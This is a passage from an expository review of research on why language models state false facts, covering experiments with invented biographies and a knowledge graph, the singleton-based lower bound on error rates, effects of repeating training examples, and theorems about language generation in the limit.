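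The model's confidence was lower on average for people outside its training data than for people in it, and a method of detecting errors might use that difference. But the training did not teach the model to respond differently to unfamiliar names. Every person in the corpus came with a full set of details, and no name was followed by a statement that the person's details were unknown. Adding more biographies of the same kind would not supply such an example.

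Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, it lost much of the information it had memorised about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. It learned the new facts only with longer training, and the early loss was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover some of the lost information but did not prevent the initial loss.

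The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model's mechanism for looking up facts was still intact. A much simpler network with no attention layers showed similar forgetting. The researchers concluded that the new facts mainly disrupt the stored associations. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage.

Lu and colleagues found even more severe forgetting when they trained a model on one type of fact and then another. A model trained only on who wrote various books got 76% of the authors right. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it got none of the authors right. This may partly explain why large models recall rare facts poorly, since a fact that appears only early in training has a long time to be overwritten. It also means that adding text late in training can reduce what a model knows. Later experiments test whether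 fine-tuning on unknown facts also encourages a model to guess.

### A corpus with every fact listed

Experiments with invented biographies show how models store facts, but Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) measured false answers directly in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of real facts. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, the relation "track" and a song title. The researchers put a marker before each part, joined the parts into a string and trained models to predict the strings token by token. To test a model, they gave it the subject and relation and let it complete the object.

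An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the graph lists for that subject and relation. The models could not abstain, so the hallucination rate in this study is the share of generated answers that are false.

When an ordinary model gives a false answer, it may never have seen the fact, may have seen it without memorising it, or may have memorised a falsehood from the corpus. Hron and colleagues ruled out the last possibility by treating the graph as correct. To separate the other two, they held back 19,311 facts from every model's training. They divided the graph by subject, so that the facts about a person or album were either all included in training or all held back. Otherwise, a model might have worked out a held-back age from a birth date in its training data. They also dropped cases with more than 20 correct answers.

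The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The researchers trained them on three amounts of data:

| Share of the graph | Facts | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6.5 million | 1 to 200 |
| 10% | about 65 million | 1 to 20 |
| 100% | about 558 million | 1 or 2 |

Each fact appeared once per pass, so the corpus could grow only by adding new facts, never by repeating old ones.

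### More facts, more errors

For a given set of facts, larger models and longer training produced fewer false answers. But when Hron and colleagues added more facts without changing the model size or the number of passes over the data, the models gave more false answers about facts they had seen in training. This reverses the usual pattern, in which more training text improves a model's predictions.

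Models trained for the same number of passes saw each fact equally often, so a lack of repetition cannot explain the difference between these runs. The model with ten times the data also trained for ten times as many steps, but it had to fit more facts into the same number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model had room for only about one bit per fact in the 1% set and a tenth of a bit in the 10% set. The largest had room for about 500 and 50 bits per fact, respectively.

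The largest model should therefore have had more than enough capacity for the 1% set. Even so, models of every size needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest error rate, whereas developers usually train on most of their corpus once or a few times. This result is the clearest case of facts going unlearned despite spare capacity, because there was no web text to compete with them.

Hron and colleagues tested each model on the facts in its own training set, so the questions changed along with the corpus. Models recalled a given fact from the smaller set less reliably when they had ten times as many facts to learn. But the model trained on the smaller set had never seen most of the facts in the larger one, so the model with more data could have done better if both had been tested on the larger set. The results therefore don't settle whether the larger corpus made the models worse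 overall.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, proved a lower bound that separates these two effects. They imagine N questions, each with K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate over all N questions is at least

(M / N) × δ(B / M) + (1 − M / N) × (1 − 1 / K)

In the first part, δ(B / M) is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions when the learner has B / M bits for each. It is zero if B / M is at least log₂ K. With less memory, the learner must get some seen questions wrong. The second part covers unseen questions, on which the learner can only guess.

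Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner has 332 bits of memory, just enough to store 100 answers perfectly. If it sees 100 answers, it gets all of those right and guesses 90 of the other 900 correctly, for a total of 190. If it sees 200, it gets about 26% of them wrong even when it uses its memory as well as possible. It then gets about 148 of the seen questions and 80 of the others right, or 228 in total, so the extra data makes it more accurate overall but less reliable on the questions it has seen.

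A learner could also avoid the first problem by storing only some of the facts and ignoring the rest. Wang and colleagues stress that limited memory alone need not make more data harmful. The harm to seen facts arises when all of them have to share the memory, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model ignore some facts entirely. Wang and colleagues' bound describes the best possible learner, so it doesn't show how close Hron and colleagues' networks came to it.

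### What a low error rate cost

The largest model that Hron and colleagues trained still gave false answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen, even after up to 200 passes through the smallest data set. Some of these errors came from sampling each token at random, and the rate fell to about 1.5% when the researchers always chose the most likely token.

Many questions had several correct answers, such as a paper's authors, and a model that always takes the most likely token keeps giving the same one. The researchers drew 16 answers to each question. Less random settings produced fewer false answers but missed more of the correct ones, so a model can lower its hallucination rate simply by making fewer different claims.

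To get the rate down to 5%, a model also had to be about ten times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 guidelines recommend for that amount of data. Those guidelines are designed to get the best average prediction from a fixed amount of computing, and memorising every fact takes more computing. The ratio comes from a corpus in which almost every entry needs memorising, so it may not apply to models trained on the web.

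On the held-back facts, no model had a hallucination rate below 50%. A model can get some of these facts right because some objects are easy to guess from the subject or the relation. In Lu and colleagues' company data, for instance, a model could predict the longitude of an unseen company if its name included the name of a region, whereas song titles and birth dates offer no such clue.

Past a certain point, further training made the models worse on these unseen facts, even as they improved on the ones they had seen. The effect was stronger when the researchers always took the most likely token. Repeating a corpus dozens of times to fix its facts in memory may therefore reduce a model's ability to make sensible guesses about other facts. Repeating only selected passages could take less compute, but the experiment did not test this.

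### Finding the errors that remain

If some false answers are unavoidable, a second system might detect them. Hron and colleagues asked each model for five answers to every question from its training data, labelled the answers true or false, and trained detectors to tell them apart. One kind of detector took the complete answer as input, and another used the model's internal numbers at each token. Retraining all of the model's parameters to make a detector worked better than adding a small classifier to the unchanged model.

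The researchers point out that the detectors' apparent gain in accuracy as the language models grew is misleading. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time.

They therefore looked at precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall, the share of false answers that the detector flags. Plotting precision against recall at different detection thresholds gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better detector. By this measure, the detectors did worse on larger and longer-trained models. Hron and colleagues concluded that the fewer false answers a model gives, the harder they are to detect.

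This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the area under the curve depends on how often the language model is wrong, although the researchers describe it as independent of that. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half of a model's answers are false, 89% of the flagged answers will be false. If only 5% are false, the figure drops to 30%, even though the detector separates true from false equally well in both cases. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if the larger models' errors were no harder to recognise. The researchers acknowledge that the imbalance between true and false answers had a strong effect and that they did little to adjust for it.

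Low precision is still a problem for anyone using such a detector. If seven in ten alarms are false, acting on all of them means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues found a similar loss of correct answers when they simulated a model that declines doubtful questions. The detectors were also tested only on facts that had been in the training data, so the results don't show whether answers about entirely unseen subjects would be easier to catch.

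### How far this resembles web text

Every fact added to the knowledge graph is new and appears in one fixed form, whereas new web documents also repeat old facts, often in different words. Hron and colleagues suggest that this repetition explains why more web text usually helps. Kandpal and colleagues' results support that view, since accuracy rose with the number of documents that mention a fact.

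Varied wording does not seem to use extra capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly more when each exposure had a new wording than when they saw the same biography 1,000 times. Models also learn grammar and other general patterns from web text, which a list of database entries barely contains. These patterns can improve a model's predictions even if it memorises no additional facts.

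The graph is a better stand-in for the long tail of facts that few documents mention, which are mostly what a larger corpus adds. But it makes facts easier to memorise than a real corpus does, because the models could go through the data 20 or 200 times, while an obscure fact in a real corpus may appear only a handful of times. There is a theorem specifically about the number of facts that appear exactly once.

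None of these studies reproduces the full range from very common to very rare facts at the scale of a commercial model. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, acknowledges that a steeply uneven distribution of exposures might be more realistic, but it gives every person 100 exposures because rare items make the comparisons noisier. Lu and Zhang vary the number of exposures and include web text, but their model is thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. Larger models may need fewer exposures per fact, so the range of 10 to 100 may not apply to them.

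The biography and graph experiments did not train models to decline to answer. In most tests, the models had to complete a missing value. Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned some models on direct questions about people's details, paired with the correct answers. The results therefore show how adding facts affects what a model memorises, but not how often a model that can say "I don't know" would still invent an answer.

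## The birthday theorem: facts seen once and the rate of error

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on the rate of false statements that applies to models of any size and design, whereas the biography and knowledge-graph experiments measured particular small models. The limit depends on the number of singletons, or monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training corpus. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which OpenAI first released as a preprint in September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain.

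A language model gives every possible string some probability, so it will eventually produce a false one. Kalai and Vempala point this out and add that it would hardly matter if the probability of producing a false string were tiny. Their theorem concerns how often a model produces false strings.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

Suppose someone builds a corpus by drawing N true statements of people's birthdays at random from a much larger supply, in which famous people come up often and obscure people rarely. The chance that the next draw would concern a person whom the corpus does not mention is called the missing mass. It seems impossible to know, since it depends on people who are not in the corpus. But Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

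missing mass ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

We can see why this works by removing one statement from the corpus and checking whether the rest mention the same person. They do unless that person was a singleton. The number of singletons divided by N is therefore the share of statements that would be new to the rest of the corpus, and the next statement should be new about as often.

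The algebra gives the same answer. If fact i has probability p_i of coming up in each draw, then

expected missing mass = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^N

expected number of singletons / N = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N − 1)

The two sums differ only in the exponent and are never more than 1/N apart, however uneven the probabilities are. With a million statements, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time, under the guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

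The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 1,000 statements mention 50 famous people 16 times each and 200 obscure people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once.

The theorem concerns errors about people who are not in the corpus. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how much the corpus has left out. The theorem does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model with a perfect memory would know all 250 of these birthdays.

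### Why a good predictor of text states falsehoods

A model can lack facts without making errors. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But both are poor predictors of new text, and pretraining rewards good prediction. The proof therefore needs an assumption about calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match real text.

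Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts rather than tokens. Older trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish and so rarely produce anything definite enough to be a false fact. The new definition groups statements that a model produces with about the same probability, say one in a million each. The model is calibrated if, on average, each statement in the group also makes up one in a million real statements.

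A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods, because its probabilities only have to be right on average. For example, a model can be calibrated even if it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays for an unfamiliar person.

Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. The preprint from OpenAI gives a short argument for why. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and then rescale everything so that the total is still one. If the model had been giving that group too much or too little probability overall, some value of s other than 1 would reduce the training loss. In fact, the size of the mismatch, δ, is exactly how fast the loss changes as s moves away from 1:

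δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

Here L is the loss after rescaling. Once training has minimised the loss, δ should be close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. Some evidence suggests this happens in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, although Kalai and Vempala note that this isn't the kind of calibration they define.

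### From writing text to judging it

The 2023 proof covered only text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument, showing that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

They imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as in the training corpus, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all plausible ones. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| is their number, the rule is to accept a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then states that

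err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors.
- δ is the calibration gap, meaning the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

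The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The model accepts an error only when it gives that text a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The argument for valid texts that the model rejects relies on calibration. Suppose these texts make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Almost all of the 20% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 10% that the rejected texts contribute to err_iiv.

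Anything that makes valid text hard to recognise therefore leads to errors in generation, and more data does not fix every cause. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of" it has no basis for preferring "her mind" to "his mind". If half of its prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

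### The bound for birthdays

If a person is missing from the corpus, the trained model doesn't depend on that person's birthday, so the proof can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates for this person. It will wrongly reject the true date 80% of the time and wrongly accept a random false date 20% of the time. Since half the test items are valid and half are errors, it misclassifies 50% of the items about this person. Accepting more or fewer dates doesn't change this rate, because any reduction in one kind of mistake increases the other by the same amount.

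This links the error rate to the singletons:

error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate ≥ 2 × ½ × missing mass ≈ singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A base model, which has had only pretraining, should then give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

The exact result includes some corrections. With N training examples, at least 99% of the time,

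err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the corrections total about two percentage points with 100 million training examples, so the model must err at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the correction for sample size alone is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%.

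Kalai and Vempala's original formula was much weaker for birthdays. At the same level of certainty, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays this is 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula gives no minimum error rate when the singleton rate is 20%. It was better suited to facts with very many false versions. Their main example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. If half of all posts of this kind appear only once, about half of the similar statements a calibrated model produces should be false.

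The newer bound on the error rate cannot be raised much without further assumptions, because a calibrated learner can come close to it. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer it sees and picks at random when it has not seen the answer. With a singleton rate of 20%, it errs about 19.9% of the time, give or take sampling error.

Real base models probably do worse than this ideal learner, which has unlimited memory and learns each fact from a single example. Lu and Zhang's small model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in training. Real corpora also contain falsehoods, whereas the theorem assumes that every statement in the corpus is true.

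The 20% also applies only when questions ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the corpus, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than an obscure person's. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

Adding statements such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the corpus does not remove the problem either, because the theorem allows for them. Suppose 90% of the replies to birthday questions in the corpus give a date and 10% decline to answer. When asked about people it has never seen, the ideal calibrated learner also declines 10% of the time and guesses the other 90%, because it matches the corpus's rate of abstention and does not abstain more when it lacks the answer.

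### What ten times as much text would do

The effect of a larger corpus on the bound depends on how fast the singleton rate falls, which Kalai and Vempala do not calculate. Under Zipf's law, singletons remain a constant share of all distinct facts as a corpus grows, but their share of all mentions, which is what matters for the bound, slowly shrinks.

The following illustration is not a measurement of any real corpus. Suppose that the fact at frequency rank r has a probability proportional to r^(−1.24). In a corpus of N mentions, facts with a probability well above 1/N have almost certainly appeared, and most facts with a probability well below 1/N have not. The boundary between them lies at a rank proportional to N^(1/1.24). Adding up the probabilities of all the facts beyond it gives

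missing mass ∝ N^(−0.24/1.24) ≈ N^(−0.19)

If the missing mass starts at 20%, ten times as much data cuts it to about 13%, and a hundred times as much cuts it to about 8%. Halving it takes 36 times as much data, so a developer starting from 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B trained on, would need about 540 trillion. Reducing it from 20% to 1% would take about five million times as much data.

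These figures are very sensitive to the exponent:

| Exponent of the power law | Missing mass after 10 times the data | After 100 times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16% | 13% | about 2,000 times |
| 1.24 | 13% | 8% | 36 times |
| 1.5 | 9% | 4% | 8 times |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 4 times |

All rows start from a missing mass of 20%. The calculation assumes that the added text is similar to the existing text. A developer who added a large archive of obituaries might reduce errors about birthdays faster than the table suggests. But developers usually remove duplicate documents, which Kalai and Vempala mention as one reason why many facts may appear only once even in a corpus that covers most of the web.

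Country capitals are different because there are only about 200 of them. If the least-mentioned capital accounts for one in 10,000 mentions of capitals, there is a 37% chance that it has not appeared after 10,000 mentions, and about a one in 22,000 chance after 100,000. Once a corpus is large enough to cover a closed set, the missing mass falls exponentially toward zero. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong.

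The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so the same model can have a high minimum error rate for birthdays and none for capitals. But a minimum of zero does not rule out errors. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most books and articles should appear in a corpus many times. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, which the theorem does not explain. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, and Kalai and colleagues add that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

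For birthdays and other arbitrary facts, the theorem supports the weak hypothesis that more data makes fabrication rarer, because the minimum error rate it guarantees falls as the missing mass falls. It doesn't refute the strong hypothesis that enough text would end fabrication. Kalai and colleagues say a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free data would produce no falsehoods. Other impossibility proofs deal with learners that have unlimited examples. For finite corpora, the theorem implies that a calibrated base model will keep making errors, and the illustration suggests these errors could decline very slowly.

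### Repeating a few examples

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied how singletons, calibration and false statements are related. They first tested bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 rows and had it generate 10,000 new ones. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly facts repeated. As the rate rose, the share of false rows increased roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

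A rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton does not necessarily violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models' calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose. Bigram models are an imperfect test because a bigram model no longer has access to the film when it picks a year, so it can mix up facts it has seen. The number of rows was also fixed, so samples with fewer singletons contained fewer distinct facts. The result therefore shows what happens when a corpus of constant size repeats more of its facts, which may differ from what happens when the corpus grows.

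Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on biographies of invented people. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. As with the bigram models, a lower rate led to fewer false statements.

The researchers also tried to make the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In one run, where 27.65% of the facts were singletons, they trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate, here the share of freely generated statements that were false, fell by roughly 40%. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved the rate in some cases. Giving every example the same extra weight had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

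The timing mattered, and it mattered differently for the two families:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | little or no change in hallucination | lower hallucination |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% lower hallucination | higher hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages did not help in any of the four models. The widely quoted 40% reduction came from T5, which has separate components for reading its input and writing its output. GPT-2 uses a single component for both, as most current chatbots do, and the same procedure made it worse.

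Miao and Kearns think copying birthdays in the corpus reduces errors by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts. The model then produces those facts more often and is less likely to make statements in which it has low confidence. The copies add no information about people missing from the corpus, so they can't reduce errors by filling gaps. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that copying could bias a model towards the repeated facts, and compare this to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

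That would be a serious limitation for anyone asking a model questions. A model that is free to choose its subject can avoid errors by sticking to what it knows, but a user who asks for a particular person's birthday chooses the subject. Miao and Kearns tested such cases separately by giving T5-small the start of a sentence about a person and checking how it completed it. After the repetition began, the error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then levelled off near where it had been, whereas without the repetition it continued to fall. The repetition thus reduced false statements in free writing but left the model somewhat worse at recalling facts on request than it would otherwise have been. Hron and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made their models' answers less random.

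Kalai and colleagues say that this work largely corroborates the theorem. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two reviewers. Miao and Kearns report that the numerical relationship between the three quantities varied a great deal between models and data sets, so they draw only qualitative conclusions from it. They expect that repeating only the singletons would work better, but they did not test this.

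### Objections and ways around the bound

*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind Kalai and Vempala's result and distinguishes proofs that some hallucination must exist from proofs about its rate. One version of the 2023 bound subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the corpus. That version gives no minimum hallucination rate once the number of documents exceeds roughly the ratio of unseen statements to true facts, which leaves open the possibility that a large enough corpus would avoid hallucination altogether. Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on corpus size by also assuming that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same expected probability of appearing in real text. *Innovation* adds lower bounds that complement theirs.

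The objection is weaker against the 2026 theorem, which compares the number of right and wrong answers to each question rather than across the whole corpus. But that theorem makes the strong assumption that each correct answer is random and independent of all the others, which is plausible for birthdays but not for most facts. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that someone with regular lunch habits is easier to predict, and that a model that learns such habits may hallucinate less. They also assume that each document contains at most one fact, and accept that real documents, which often contain several, might allow a lower error rate.

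The bound is hard to check on a commercial model. Measuring calibration over facts requires adding up the probabilities of every way to state each fact, which Kalai and Vempala say is intractable for many models. Developers also keep their corpora secret, so outsiders cannot count the singletons. The 20% in the birthday example is hypothetical.

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only calibrated models. According to the preprint from OpenAI, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although many people have argued that it is inevitable in general, some of them citing results like this one. A program could look up questions in a fixed database, use a calculator for arithmetic and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

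The formula allows for this through δ. Suppose a model has memorised every birthday in a corpus with a missing mass of 20%, and declines to answer about anyone else. In real text, 20% of the statements give birthdays that are not in the corpus, and the model never produces them. Its δ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a minimum error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model should be poorly calibrated in this sense after successful post-training.

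In the theorem, calibration means that a model's output matches the statistics of its training text, whereas it usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declines to guess birthdays is uncalibrated in the theorem's sense but can still report its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question falsely, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error in the usual sense.

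The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a chatbot trained to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers that persist after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

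## What unlimited examples can and cannot guarantee

The minimum error rate in the birthday theorem falls as a corpus covers more people. Several theorems address whether enough text would remove errors altogether, by assuming that a learner keeps receiving correct examples for ever. Their results seem to conflict, because in one a generator eventually stops making errors and in another every model makes infinitely many. The results differ because the theorems differ in what the learner has to produce and what counts as an error.

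### A game between an adversary and a generator

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an adversary. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements of some kind. The generator has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears.

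After each example, the generator outputs a string and gets no feedback on whether the string is valid. It succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples.

In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name K instead. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages.

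Suppose the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of integers that either run upwards forever from a starting point or run forever in both directions. If the examples include 7 and 12, K must also contain 17, 22, 27 and so on, so the generator can safely output these forever. Naming the sequence is much harder. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "all integers from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "all integers from −1 up", then repeats the process with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner never makes the next of these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upwards forever, and that guess would have been correct. Otherwise, K is the set of all integers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

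### How the generator succeeds

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed with any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The obvious strategy of generating from the first language on the list that fits all the examples can fail forever, because if L₁ contains all of the target language K plus other strings, no example from K will ever rule it out.

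Their generator gives priority to narrower candidates. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples. A remaining candidate is critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list. The generator then picks the last critical candidate and outputs the first string in it that has not appeared as an example.

For example, let the list be the positive integers, the multiples of 6, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, in that order, and let K be the even numbers.

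| Step | New example | Candidate in use | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | all positive integers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 6 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | even numbers | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 8 | multiples of 4 | 16 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | even numbers | 6 | yes |

The method works because if a candidate ahead of K lacks some string in K, the generator discards it once the adversary reveals that string. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so eventually all those that remain contain K, and K is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K, so the generator can safely use the last one, even though it never finds out which candidate is K.

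If the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough no matter which one the adversary picks, but the theorem gives no such limit in advance for an infinite list.

The guarantee also depends on clean examples. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal results in this field, covers the case where an adversary can feed the generator's earlier outputs back to it as examples. A deterministic generator that has to name a candidate inside K can then fail even when the list has only three candidates. This roughly resembles training on web text that includes the output of earlier models.

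### The price of covering everything

The generator can succeed by being narrow, as when it switched to multiples of 4. A chatbot that stated only a few safe facts would be accurate but not very useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could avoid errors and still cover all of K.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most interesting collections of languages, no number of examples lets a generator avoid both invalid strings and omissions. To avoid both, the set of strings it can produce must eventually match the target language K, leaving aside the examples it has seen. A generator that achieved this would also solve Gold's problem of identifying K from examples. One could compare its possible outputs with each candidate language on longer and longer stretches of strings, and the first candidate that kept matching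 would be K. Such a generator therefore cannot exist where identification is impossible.

This proof requires a way to check whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a check exists for any model that generates text one token at a time. They also report that later work extended the result to generators without this property.

However, the theorem counts a model as failing if it can produce any invalid string, no matter how improbable. An ordinary language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so it fails this test whatever its training data. The theorem therefore implies nothing about how often a model makes errors.

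A generator can still achieve weaker kinds of coverage. Kleinberg and Wei later found one that stops making errors and still outputs at least half of K over time, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. No generator can guarantee more than half, because strings that the adversary reveals first no longer count as new. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that a generator can miss only a negligible fraction of K if it may repeat known strings in any fixed share of its outputs, however small.

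Strauss and colleagues also let the adversary permanently withhold part of K, which is closer to how a real corpus works. If the generator must eventually stop making errors, the coverage they can guarantee falls towards zero as the adversary reveals a smaller share of K. If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that approaches zero, coverage can approach 100%.

The generator mixes safe outputs with occasional exploration, which can be as simple as trying every possible string in turn, at longer and longer intervals. It would then eventually output every valid string that the adversary had withheld, along with every invalid one. For a missing birthday, it would eventually state the right date and all 364 wrong ones, so stating the right date would not mean that it had learned the fact.

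Examples labelled invalid make a bigger difference. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, a generator can cover K without errors for any countable collection. The obstacle had been overly broad candidates, which valid examples never contradict. In the even-number example, learning that 3 is invalid would rule out "all positive integers".

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for using human feedback in post-training. The underlying result, also from Gold, assumes that every string eventually appears with a correct label. For arbitrary facts, those labels must come from someone who already knows the answer, since marking all 364 wrong dates for a birthday reveals the right one.

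### Facts with no pattern

Assuming that the collection is countable is a strong assumption, because it means the truth has some finite position on a list that the generator can search. Panigrahi and colleagues studied collections too large to list. On some of these, a generator can never stop making errors but can make them ever more rarely. For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection on which no generator can guarantee a lower rate.

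In the worst case, the generator never outputs a correct string. This can happen when the candidates are all the infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary starts with 1. If the generator outputs 50, the adversary reveals 51 next and only larger numbers after that, so 50 is not in K. The adversary can do this at every step, because the numbers in any infinite increasing sequence form one of the candidate sets.

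Birthdays are similar if the supply of people is endless and any assignment of dates to them is possible. Whenever the generator guesses a date for someone new, the adversary can make a different date the correct one. Real birthdays do not change in response to guesses, but seeing more of other people's birthdays would still not improve guesses about someone new.

### Building a truth that every model gets wrong

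In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a different argument to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a language model as a program that turns each input into one output, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training.

The proof adapts Cantor's diagonal argument. Take a class of models, such as all those that run within a certain time limit, and list every model at every stage of training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the correct answers, f, so that

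f(s_i) ≠ h_i(s_i) for every i

The first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on down the list. More training does not prevent these errors, because the list already includes every later stage of training. To give each model infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose the correct answer f(s_i) to differ from the answers that all the models up to h_i give to s_i, so h₃, for example, is wrong about s₃ and every question after it.

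This argument is weak as a claim about ordinary questions because it depends on choosing the truth after the models have answered. It shows that every model in the class would be wrong in some conceivable world, but not that any of them is wrong in ours. If the truth is fixed first and is computable, some program gets every answer right. For example, a program could answer every question about which city is a country's capital by looking it up in a short table.

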